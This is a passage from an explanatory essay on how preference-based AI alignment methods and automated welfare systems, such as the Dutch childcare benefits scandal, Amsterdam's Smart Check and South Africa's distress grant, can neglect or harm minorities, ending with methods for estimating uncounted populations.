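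Suppose a question has two answers, X and Y. For 99% of people, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, and for the other 1% the values are reversed. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, X wins 99% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores differ by $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. A chat model that answered in proportion to these odds would give Y 1% of the time.

Training can easily shrink even that 1% to almost nothing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a setting, the tilt strength, that controls how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. If the original model gave both answers equally often, doubling the tilt from 1 to 2 would square the odds in favour of the majority's answer, raising them from 99:1 to 9,801:1. The minority's answer would then appear about once in 10,000 replies. Seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow in the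 same way.

A developer who skipped the comparisons and maximised average welfare directly would treat the minority no better. If the model gives X with probability $q$, average welfare is

$$0.99\,q + 0.01\,(1-q) = 0.01 + 0.98\,q$$

Every increase in $q$ raises the average, so the best policy is to give X every time. The average is then 0.99, and the minority gets nothing.

A group's influence also depends on how many of its members are annotators. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that picks each answer with the probability its reward model implies. They prove that, under their assumptions, the model affects everyone's welfare exactly as if the developer had drawn an annotator at random for each question and followed that person's choice. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons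 therefore gets 1% of the influence, and a group with no annotators gets none.

### Distortion

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose everyone scores 50 under outcome A, and a change would give 99% of people only 0.3 points each but take 40 points from each of the other 1%. The average would fall by about 0.1, but 99% of people would still choose the change. If everyone reliably chose the option that was better for them, the reward model would score this change as highly as one that gave the majority 5 points each. Pooled choices can therefore favor a change that lowers the average.

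Gölz and colleagues measure this failure with a ratio they call distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average welfare}}{\text{average welfare achieved}}$$

A method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio across all possible populations, and 1 is perfect. They give each answer $x$ a value $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each person, who then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

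$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

When $\beta$ is high, people nearly always choose what they prefer. When it is lower, someone who barely prefers X will often choose Y, so inconsistent choices give some information about how strong a preference is.

This information isn't enough when the choices come from many different people. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

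$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the general form of the example behind this limit, in which a minority has an intense need. With $\beta = 5$, suppose 19.9% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses its answer, and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time. These tendencies cancel, so every comparison comes out 50–50, and no algorithm can tell which answer the minority needs. Choosing that answer would give an average value of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for any other.

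RLHF can do much worse than the theoretical limit. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training must keep the model close to the original. If the developer picks the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, the distortion may be unbounded. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote.

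Nika Haghtalab, who worked on that result, also worked on a 2026 reply that is more favorable to RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues). It studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without a mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If there is a mismatch, the distortion also grows with its size, measured on a logarithmic scale. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

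The reply defends RLHF well as a way to raise the average, but it doesn't show that RLHF treats minorities well. In the 99-to-1 example, a model that always answers X has a distortion of exactly 1, although it never gives the minority what it wants. Reducing distortion helps a minority whose needs are intense enough to change which answer has the highest average, as in the 19.9% example. It can hurt smaller groups or groups with milder needs.

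### Training for the worst-off group

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which applies maximin to groups of annotators. The developer sorts the annotators into groups, fits a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group, and trains the chat model to help whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g] - \text{penalty for drifting}\Big)$$

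Here $\pi$ is the chat model's policy, or how often it gives each answer. Without the penalty, the best policy in the 99-to-1 example is to give X and Y equally often. Both groups then get 0.5, and the average falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies in full, since 99% of people each lose 0.5 so that the other 1% can each gain 0.5.

MaxMin-RLHF also requires information about what the worst-off group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the method's original experiments, in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it, and the two groups approached parity only when the minority made up about 20% of the population.

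A system designed to put the worst-off first can still misjudge what they want if it has too little data on them, a problem surveys also have with small groups. If a company collects 10,000 preference comparisons and 1% of them come from a minority, the minority's reward model is fitted to only 100 and has about ten times the error of one fitted to all 10,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose SharedRep-RLHF, a method that learns part of the reward model from everyone. It uses all the comparisons to find features people in general care about, such as brevity or accuracy. It then uses each group's own comparisons to estimate how much weight that group gives each feature. They tested it on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

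| Minority's share | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A version of MaxMin-RLHF that knew the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths, so both methods left the minority well short of what was possible. Sharing data helped most when the minority was small. Sharing data did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF on maths once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own.

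The models were small, and formulas stood in for the people. The researchers also gave the two groups shared preferences for short film reviews and correct mathematics. A religious minority may care about something that almost nobody else has an opinion on, such as how an undertaker handles a body. Comparisons from the majority would teach a system little about that.

### Different answers for different groups

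A chat service often knows something about its users, so it doesn't have to give them all the same answer. In the 99-to-1 example, giving X to the majority and Y to the minority brings everyone to 1, so nobody has to compromise.

Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm for this that works even when groups overlap. The developer first lists the groups, and the algorithm keeps a mix of answers and a weight for each group. A user who belongs to several groups receives a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. When the user compares two answers, the algorithm updates the mix of every group the user belongs to. It needs only one comparison from each person.

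Their guarantee covers every named group at once. With high probability, no single mix of answers would beat what a group's members receive by more than a small margin, if the members voted on it. For a group with a share $p_g$ of the population, after $T$ comparisons, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T\,p_g}}$$

A group one-tenth the size needs about ten times as many comparisons in total. This growth is much slower than the sixth-power growth in the simplest estimate for multicalibration, and adding more groups to the list raises the total very little.

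The guarantee still requires a lot of people. Suppose there are two answers and two named groups, one containing everyone and the other a 1% minority. The formula requires about 5.2 million comparisons, each from a different person, for 95% confidence that no alternative would win by more than 10 percentage points in either group. The three-outcome country has only a million people. However, formulas like this tend to overestimate the number needed, and the algorithm did well in practice with about 3,000.

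That test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Brodkey and colleagues divided these people into overlapping groups by age, gender, coffee expertise, whether they had children and whether they worked from home. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons for training and measured welfare using the ratings of people held out of training. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single mix for that group.

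| Method | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, with every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, a distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78% of what its best mix would have given it. Groupwise learning raised this to about 93%.

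The bottom row shows that the worst-served group did better when coffee was served at random than under either method that learned from the population as a whole. Those methods raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. Random choice had no such advantage with the blue-sky answers, because two of them were factually wrong and picking at random served everyone badly.

The coffee result is the stronger evidence because people supplied the ratings, but its groups were broad categories and none was a tiny minority. RLHF itself wasn't among the methods compared.

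This approach has two larger drawbacks for a governor. It requires a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each, and members of a persecuted sect might reasonably prefer not to be recorded. It also works only when different people can receive different things. A governor can offer different school meals to different children, but it can't flood a valley for only some of its residents.

### Welfare floors

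When one decision binds everyone, a developer can set a minimum that nobody may fall below. Wojtowicz and colleagues call their version harm-bounded alignment. It chooses the policy with the highest average welfare among those that respect everyone's floor:

$$\max \sum_{n} w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \text{ for every person } n$$

Here $w_n$ is person $n$'s weight in the average, $b_n$ is their floor, and $U_n$ is their gain over settling every question by a coin flip. A floor of zero means the system leaves nobody worse off than coin flips would. The result is the same as maximising a weighted average in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get just enough extra weight to reach it.

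With a single question and opposed preferences, a floor of zero lowers the average as much as maximin does. In the 99-to-1 example, a policy must give the minority's answer at least half the time to leave the minority no worse off than a coin flip would.

Floors work better when there are many questions, because people care about different ones. Suppose two questions come up equally often, and the majority prefers X on both while the minority prefers Y. Getting the preferred answer to the first question is worth 0.1 to each person in the majority and 0.9 to each person in the minority. On the second question, these values are reversed. A system that maximised the average would always answer X, leaving each person in the majority 0.25 better off than under coin flips and each person in the minority 0.25 worse off. With a floor of zero, nobody can be worse off than under coin flips. The system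 can meet that floor by answering Y about 56% of the time on the first question and always answering X on the second, which still leaves each person in the majority 0.22 better off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to choices people made in four settings: who should get a kidney, which recipients should get donated food, whom to save in a trolley problem, and which chatbot answers are better. They tested floors on the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators. Under the utilitarian method, RLHF, and a third method that follows a randomly drawn person, some annotators were worse off than under coin flips. With floors, nobody fell below the minimum, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose.

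A few people accounted for that loss. Their floors were hard to meet, and removing any of these people from the data would have made everyone else better off. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect minorities by writing floors into an AI governor, because if the governor also decided who counted as a participant, it could raise the average and meet every remaining floor by leaving them out.

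If decisions follow a randomly drawn person's preferences, nobody can gain by lying about their own. In all four settings, though, this method lowered average welfare compared with the utilitarian optimum, by 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was smallest where majorities were most lopsided. When people's choices were reliable, the method spread welfare more evenly than the utilitarian method or RLHF. But it gives a 1% minority only 1% of the decisions, and in theory it can be disastrous when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

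All these results assume that a fairly short list of features can describe what people want. A floor protects people only against losses those features measure, so someone could score above it while losing something the developers hadn't thought to include.

### Language models as mayors

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how trained language models share out resources. They told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town with a list of tasks to assign. Whoever got a task earned a commission, whether or not they succeeded. The researchers told each model to be fair as well as efficient, and gave it the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, after every assignment.

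The 12 townspeople were smaller language models of varying ability. There were 63 series of 50 tasks each, consisting of mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. The researchers grouped similar tasks so that the same townspeople tended to do well throughout a series. If someone failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else, so a series ran to about 100 rounds. The score was

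$$\text{score} = (1 - G) \times \frac{\text{tasks solved}}{\text{computing cost}}$$

where $G$ is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The first factor measures fairness and the second measures efficiency.

| Mayor | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 30.1 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2nd) | 29.0 | 0.531 | 59.4 |
| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 28.5 | 0.637 | 47.6 |
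| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 18.7 | 0.444 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 18.0 | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: choose at random | 27.6 | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.5 | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient few | 31.2 | 0.250 | 122.2 |
| Rule: choose among the six most efficient | 17.0 | 0.534 | 34.3 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and none matched the simple fairness rule, which broke ties in favour of the most efficient recipient. When some recipients share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, the fairness figure equals the fraction who get any, so GPT-5-High's 0.415 is about as unequal as giving all the tasks to five of the 12 recipients. Skill at conversation didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tied for first in a popular ranking of chat models.

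Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian streak and sacrifice equality for output. The models' allocations were clearly unequal, but calling them utilitarian is generous, because a mayor that maximised only output could have reached an efficiency of 122, and no model got above 70. GPT-5-High was only 14% more efficient than the fairness rule, and far less equal. Part of the explanation is that the weaker mayors relied on reputation. Each mayor saw the townspeople's scores on standard tests at the start, and the low-ranked models kept favouring high scorers even when others were delivering better value. If a governor did this with people, those with poor credentials would get few chances to prove themselves, and the country wouldn't gain much in return.

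The researchers also told nine of the models to explain their choices more briefly. With the shortest explanations, inequality rose in eight of them. Efficiency rose in only five of the nine, according to the detailed results, though Shi and colleagues say it improved. For Hunyuan-TurboS, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and efficiency from 69 to 47.

Social pressure had the opposite effect. In a sentence or two added to the instructions for ten of the models, the researchers promised rewards for equality, threatened penalties for inequality, cited evidence that fairness is the norm, or presented fairness as valuable for its own sake.

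| Added message | Change in fairness | Change in efficiency | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of reward | +0.08 | −7.3 | +1.4 |
| Threat of penalty | +0.08 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| Appeal to evidence and norms | +0.03 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly, and its fairness rose by 0.23 under threat. It is reassuring that such simple messages help. But a model that becomes fairer when threatened may not have a stable standard of fairness, and whoever writes its instructions might also be able to make it less fair.

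The benchmark shows less about minorities than its name suggests. Its townspeople are programs with no needs, and they don't belong to any groups. Even for real people, an equal number of tasks would be a poor measure of welfare, because a parent of four and a student need different amounts of work, and some tasks are much harder than others. The Gini coefficient also barely changes when only a few people lose out, so a mayor who gave one resident no work and divided it equally among the other 11 would score 0.917 for fairness, well above the 0.817 for random choice.

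All 20 models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The simple rules are more lasting, because anyone testing a newer model could check whether it beats a rule that just gives the next task to whoever has had the fewest.

### Letting people vote on the rule

A developer could let people vote instead of choosing a welfare measure. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this in a project called Democratic AI. Groups of four people played an investment game in which one player often started with more money than the other three. Each player decided how much to put into a shared fund, the fund grew, and a rule divided the proceeds.

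The researchers trained a program to design the rule. They first built simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted, then adjusted the rule to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. New groups of people then played under the program's rule and a rival rule, and voted between them. The program's rule won majorities against equal shares, against giving each player the proceeds of their own contribution, and against paying players by the fraction of their money they put in. It resembled the last rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had.

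The program found a rule that people liked better than the standard proposals. But a majority vote shows very little about how the losing side fared. In a group of four, a rule can win three votes to one by taking money from the fourth player. Many people would call that fair if the fourth player started out the richest, but the vote count would be the same if that player had started out the poorest.

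In the three-outcome example, majority voting protects the minority even less than averaging does. Outcome B, where 99% of people have 55 and 1% have 10, beats both A and C by 99 votes to 1. If the share of people at 10 grew, B would keep winning until that share reached half the country, long after B's average had fallen below C's. The winning margin also doesn't measure how much the minority would lose, since it casts the same number of votes against B whether it would lose one point or 40.

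### When models compete for users

Competition can protect minorities, because a company can profit by serving people whom its rivals ignore. Whether competition does protect them depends on the number of companies and the size of the neglected group.

Suppose $k$ companies each offer one model, which can suit either the majority or the minority, and people use only a model that suits them. The minority makes up a share $p$ of the population. If every company serves the majority, each gets a share $(1-p)/k$ of the population as users. A company that switched to the minority would get $p$, so switching pays only if

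$$p > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With two companies, both will ignore any minority smaller than a third of the population. A company gains by switching to serve a 1% minority only when there are at least 100 companies, and the cost of building a separate model raises that number further.

This can get worse through the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues studied, in which badly served users leave and the system then neglects their group further. In theoretical work published in 2022, the computer scientist Sarah Dean and colleagues found that when several systems retrain on whoever uses them, the population tends to split into segments that each use a single system. A group large enough to dominate a segment benefits, but a smaller group may end up sharing a system with people who want something else.

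Companies that can give each user different answers don't have to choose between the majority and the minority. But they still need enough comparisons from the minority to learn what it wants, and they won't get those from a group that has stopped using their products.

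## Automated welfare systems and the people they harmed

People poorly served by every chat service can manage without one, but people wrongly refused a food ration by a computer usually have nowhere else to apply. The closest real-world evidence on how an AI governor might treat such people comes from automated systems that help decide who gets benefits. Most of these systems are far simpler than a chat model, and some only compare two lists. But they affect whether millions of poor people get paid, and officials could usually cite a figure as evidence that the systems worked.

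### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, after news that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax office used a self-learning model to score claims for risk, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. A separate team investigated whole childcare agencies and could stop payments to all their customers at once.

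If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own small share of the fees, the office often demanded the entire year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials had justified the extra fraud staff by the money those staff would recover, so each demand counted as a success.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt. These parents were about 0.2% of the country's population, so their losses had no visible effect on average income.

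In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to a few hundred parents who used one agency in Eindhoven, and their lawyer began to fight the decisions. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in August 2017. A senior lawyer inside the tax office had written a memo that March advising compensation for them, but her managers set it aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. Two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating, and by 2019 the affair was a national scandal. The highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

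Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm as playing a leading role, which may be too strong. Staff picked many of the families by investigating their childcare agencies, and people chose the repayment rule. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have ruined parents under that rule, although it would have spread the harm more evenly.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

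Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid mistakes of this kind. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to an investigator, who can demand bank statements and visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to make this decision instead of the caseworker, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

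The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city gave reporters the model and ran their tests on the city's private data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the test results for the model's first version.

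| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on their applications were more often mistaken. An imperfect model generally can't equalise all these rates when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose to equalise the rate in the second row, to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

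To do this, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave more weight to those who had done nothing wrong and less to those whose applications had real problems. They did the opposite for Western nationalities. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic and was better at picking out applications to investigate.

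The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023, and the bias changed direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city stopped the pilot that November.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of everyone, the gap between women and men would be 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which would have been easy to fix, but found the reversal harder to explain.

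Officials found these biases themselves within months because they had decided beforehand to count wrongful flags by group, which few governments do. But the city hadn't checked whether applicants had children. The reporters discovered that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that correcting for nationality had widened the gap for full-time parents.

### South Africa's distress grant

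South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, or about $23. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and a computer system determined whether their income was low enough. It checked their names against government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also checked with their banks how much money had come in that month. Under the current limit of R624, someone who received R700 to pass on to a relative would not qualify.

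Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so an official who tracked only that rate would have missed the loss of 5.3 million approvals. Not all of these losses were errors, because the government had lowered the income limit at the same time. After a lawsuit, it raised the limit again, and approvals partly recovered.

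In its defence, the Treasury told the High Court that spending had never exceeded the budget, so nobody had missed out for lack of money. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) replied that the money had lasted because barriers kept eligible people out. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit but budgeted for only 10.5 million. When fewer people than expected got through the checks, the Treasury cut the budget from R44 billion to R36 billion.

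Nobody knows exactly how many people the checks wrongly refused. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 estimate by researchers that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants had been falsely rejected. The researchers inferred this from how out of date the employment records were, and their estimate predates the 2022 rules. Roberts (2026) reported that when the case went to appeal, the campaigners argued that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed. Applicants weren't allowed to submit new evidence when they appealed, so someone wrongly listed in a database had no way to correct the mistake, and the high failure rate doesn't show that the first decisions were right.

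The campaigners sued in July 2023, and the Institute for Economic Justice and another group presented sworn statements from 79 applicants. In January 2025, 33 months after the rules took effect, Judge Twala struck down the database checks, the bank checks and the online-only rule. He accepted that a grant this large needs protection against fraud, but found that the checks were intended to save money by excluding people entitled to the grant.

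The government appealed, warning that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The campaigners claim that the Treasury has pushed officials to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*).

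### Fingerprints and food in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poor Indian state, sells subsidised grain to households with ration cards. Shopkeepers had long stolen some of the grain by recording sales that never happened. In 2016 the state began introducing machines that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, India's national identity database, before each sale. A household could pass this check only if at least one member had an Aadhaar number linked to the ration card.

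The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the machines in a random order across 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries. On average, households received about as much food with the machines as without them. But for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand, the value of the food fell by about 10%. If nothing changed for everyone else, that loss lowered the average by only 2.3%, a drop that researchers can miss even in a large trial. They found the loss because they had recorded which households were linked before introducing the machines.

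The machines alone didn't reduce theft either. Theft fell sharply only in 2017, when the state started using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left and cut its deliveries accordingly. The amount of food that households received also fell sharply, because some shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain and passed the shortage on to customers. Across all the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point, according to *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025).

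In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the research gave the impression that an experiment had proved fingerprint checks cut theft. They are right, because the cuts to deliveries started everywhere at once, so the evidence that those cuts reduced theft is weaker than the evidence from the randomised trial.

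The state also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", people who were dead or had never existed. In 2017 it boasted that it had saved money by removing more than a million fake cards, a number it later lowered. That September an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Simdega district, months after officials cancelled her family's card because it had no Aadhaar link. Her mother said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. Activists publicised the case, but nobody knew how typical it was until the economists surveyed households whose cards the state had cancelled between 2016 and 2018. According to The Wire, they found that close to 88% of the cards belonged to genuine households. The results came out in 2020, about four years after the cancellations began.

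### Why the savings looked good

A government that stops paying people saves the same amount whether or not they were entitled to the money. If each person's benefit is $b$, and the system removes $F$ people who weren't entitled to it and $W$ who were, then

$$\text{reported saving} = b\,(F + W)$$

Every wrongful exclusion therefore makes the result look better. If the cancelled cards in Jharkhand were worth about the same on average, 88% of the savings came from genuine households. The error rate, $W/(F+W)$, would be more useful, but calculating it requires someone to visit the people who no longer receive anything.

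Officials rarely check what happened to the people they refused or removed, because their records cover only current cases. A refused applicant doesn't appear in next month's figures for late payments, customer satisfaction or benefits per household. Surveys that skip prisons and camps leave a similar gap, but a welfare office usually knows exactly whom it removed. Jharkhand had the list of cancelled cards and could have sampled it at any time.

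People outside the system had to expose the harm. In the Netherlands, a determined lawyer, the ombudsman and the press did this, and in South Africa, campaigners who could afford to go to court did. These channels work best when many victims have similar stories. A few hundred Dutch parents used the same childcare agency, and this helped them see that their cases were connected. People whom a model flags one by one may each assume that they made a mistake on a form.

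An AI governor could make this worse if the same system refused claims, decided appeals and published the savings. It could also make it better, because a system that handles every claim could easily pick a random sample of refusals each month for people to check. But these checks cost money, and their main result is a number that makes the government look bad.

### Human error and wider reach

Human caseworkers also exclude people, and their mistakes are often harder to find. When Amsterdam examined its staff, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. Its former data scientist Loek Berkers told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, because nobody had tried to correct the staff's bias systematically, and the city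 has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

Michigan's automated system falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. When the state reviewed the accusations, it found that 85% of those the computer had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person had played some part. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much people helped. But the 44% error rate suggests that many errors remain even when a person is involved.

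Automation can also reach people whom a paper system would miss. South Africa set up its Covid-19 grant within weeks of the first lockdown, and more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, the economists who studied Jharkhand, tested biometric payment cards in another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, in a randomised rollout covering 19 million people (*Building State Capacity*). Payments for public works became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, and people didn't lose access to the programme. One important difference from Jharkhand is that officials in Andhra Pradesh let people without a card keep collecting their money the old way. Jharkhand used similar technology, but a household that failed the biometric check there could go without food.

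Togo's use of phone data in 2020 is the best-measured example of wider reach. The government wanted to send pandemic aid to the country's poorest people but had no list of them. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed the living standards of about 10,000 phone users and trained a program to predict a person's consumption from their pattern of calls and texts. In the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas), subscribers whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day could get cash through their phones.

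The researchers then compared exclusion errors, the share of poor people each method would wrongly leave out. They could do this because their surveys included people who wouldn't qualify for aid. The phone method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. If paying by area would have missed 1,000 poor people, the phone method would have missed between 790 and 960. The phone method made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods based on a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

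That is a real improvement, and probably the best Togo could have done in a few months. But even the phone method missed roughly half of the people it was meant to find, which a count of the people paid would not show. The comparison also covered only people with phones, and about 15% of Togo's households didn't have one. De Zwart, a digital rights advocate who criticised Amsterdam's model, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Togo came close to doing that, but someone would still have had to visit households without phones in person.

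## Estimating harm to people nobody recorded

Investigators can estimate how many people are missing from all the records even if they can't visit every household. This is possible because incomplete lists usually share some names, and the number they share depends partly on how many people there were in total.

### Capture-recapture

Suppose the 10,000 worst-off people in outcome B live in camps that no surveyor visits. A charity has a list of 2,000 people it has fed there, and a group of exiles has separately collected the names of 1,500 relatives in the camps. The two lists share 300 names, so the charity reached one in five of the people the exiles know about. If it also reached one in five of everyone else, the camps hold 10,000 people, although the two lists together name only 3,200.

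For lists of sizes $a$ and $b$ that share $m$ names, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out its conditions, which human populations rarely meet. Nobody may join or leave the population between the two lists, everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and the lists must be matched without errors.

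The estimate is too low when people who are likely to be on one list are also likely to be on the other. Suppose half of the 10,000 live near a road and have a 40% chance of being on each list, while the other half live far from it and have a 4% chance. Each list then has about 2,200 names, of which 808 are on both, and the formula gives only 5,990 people. Applying it separately to the two areas gives 5,000 for each, which is correct. But the estimate for the remote area depends on just eight shared names, and if there had been twelve by chance, it would have been 3,333.

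The estimate can also be too high if families who have told one organisation about a death don't tell another, because the lists then share too few names. Someone who had no chance of being on any list doesn't affect the calculation.

### Adding a third list

With three or more lists, a method called multiple systems estimation can allow for some of this dependence. Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalysed three lists of people who died of injuries in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Hospitals had recorded 22,347 deaths, an online survey by the health ministry 7,581, and obituaries on social media 3,190. Together the lists named 29,271 different people.

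Pairing the hospital and survey lists gives an estimate of about 79,700 deaths, the hospital and obituary lists 52,000, and the survey and obituary lists 44,100. These totals differ so much that at least some of the lists must depend on each other.

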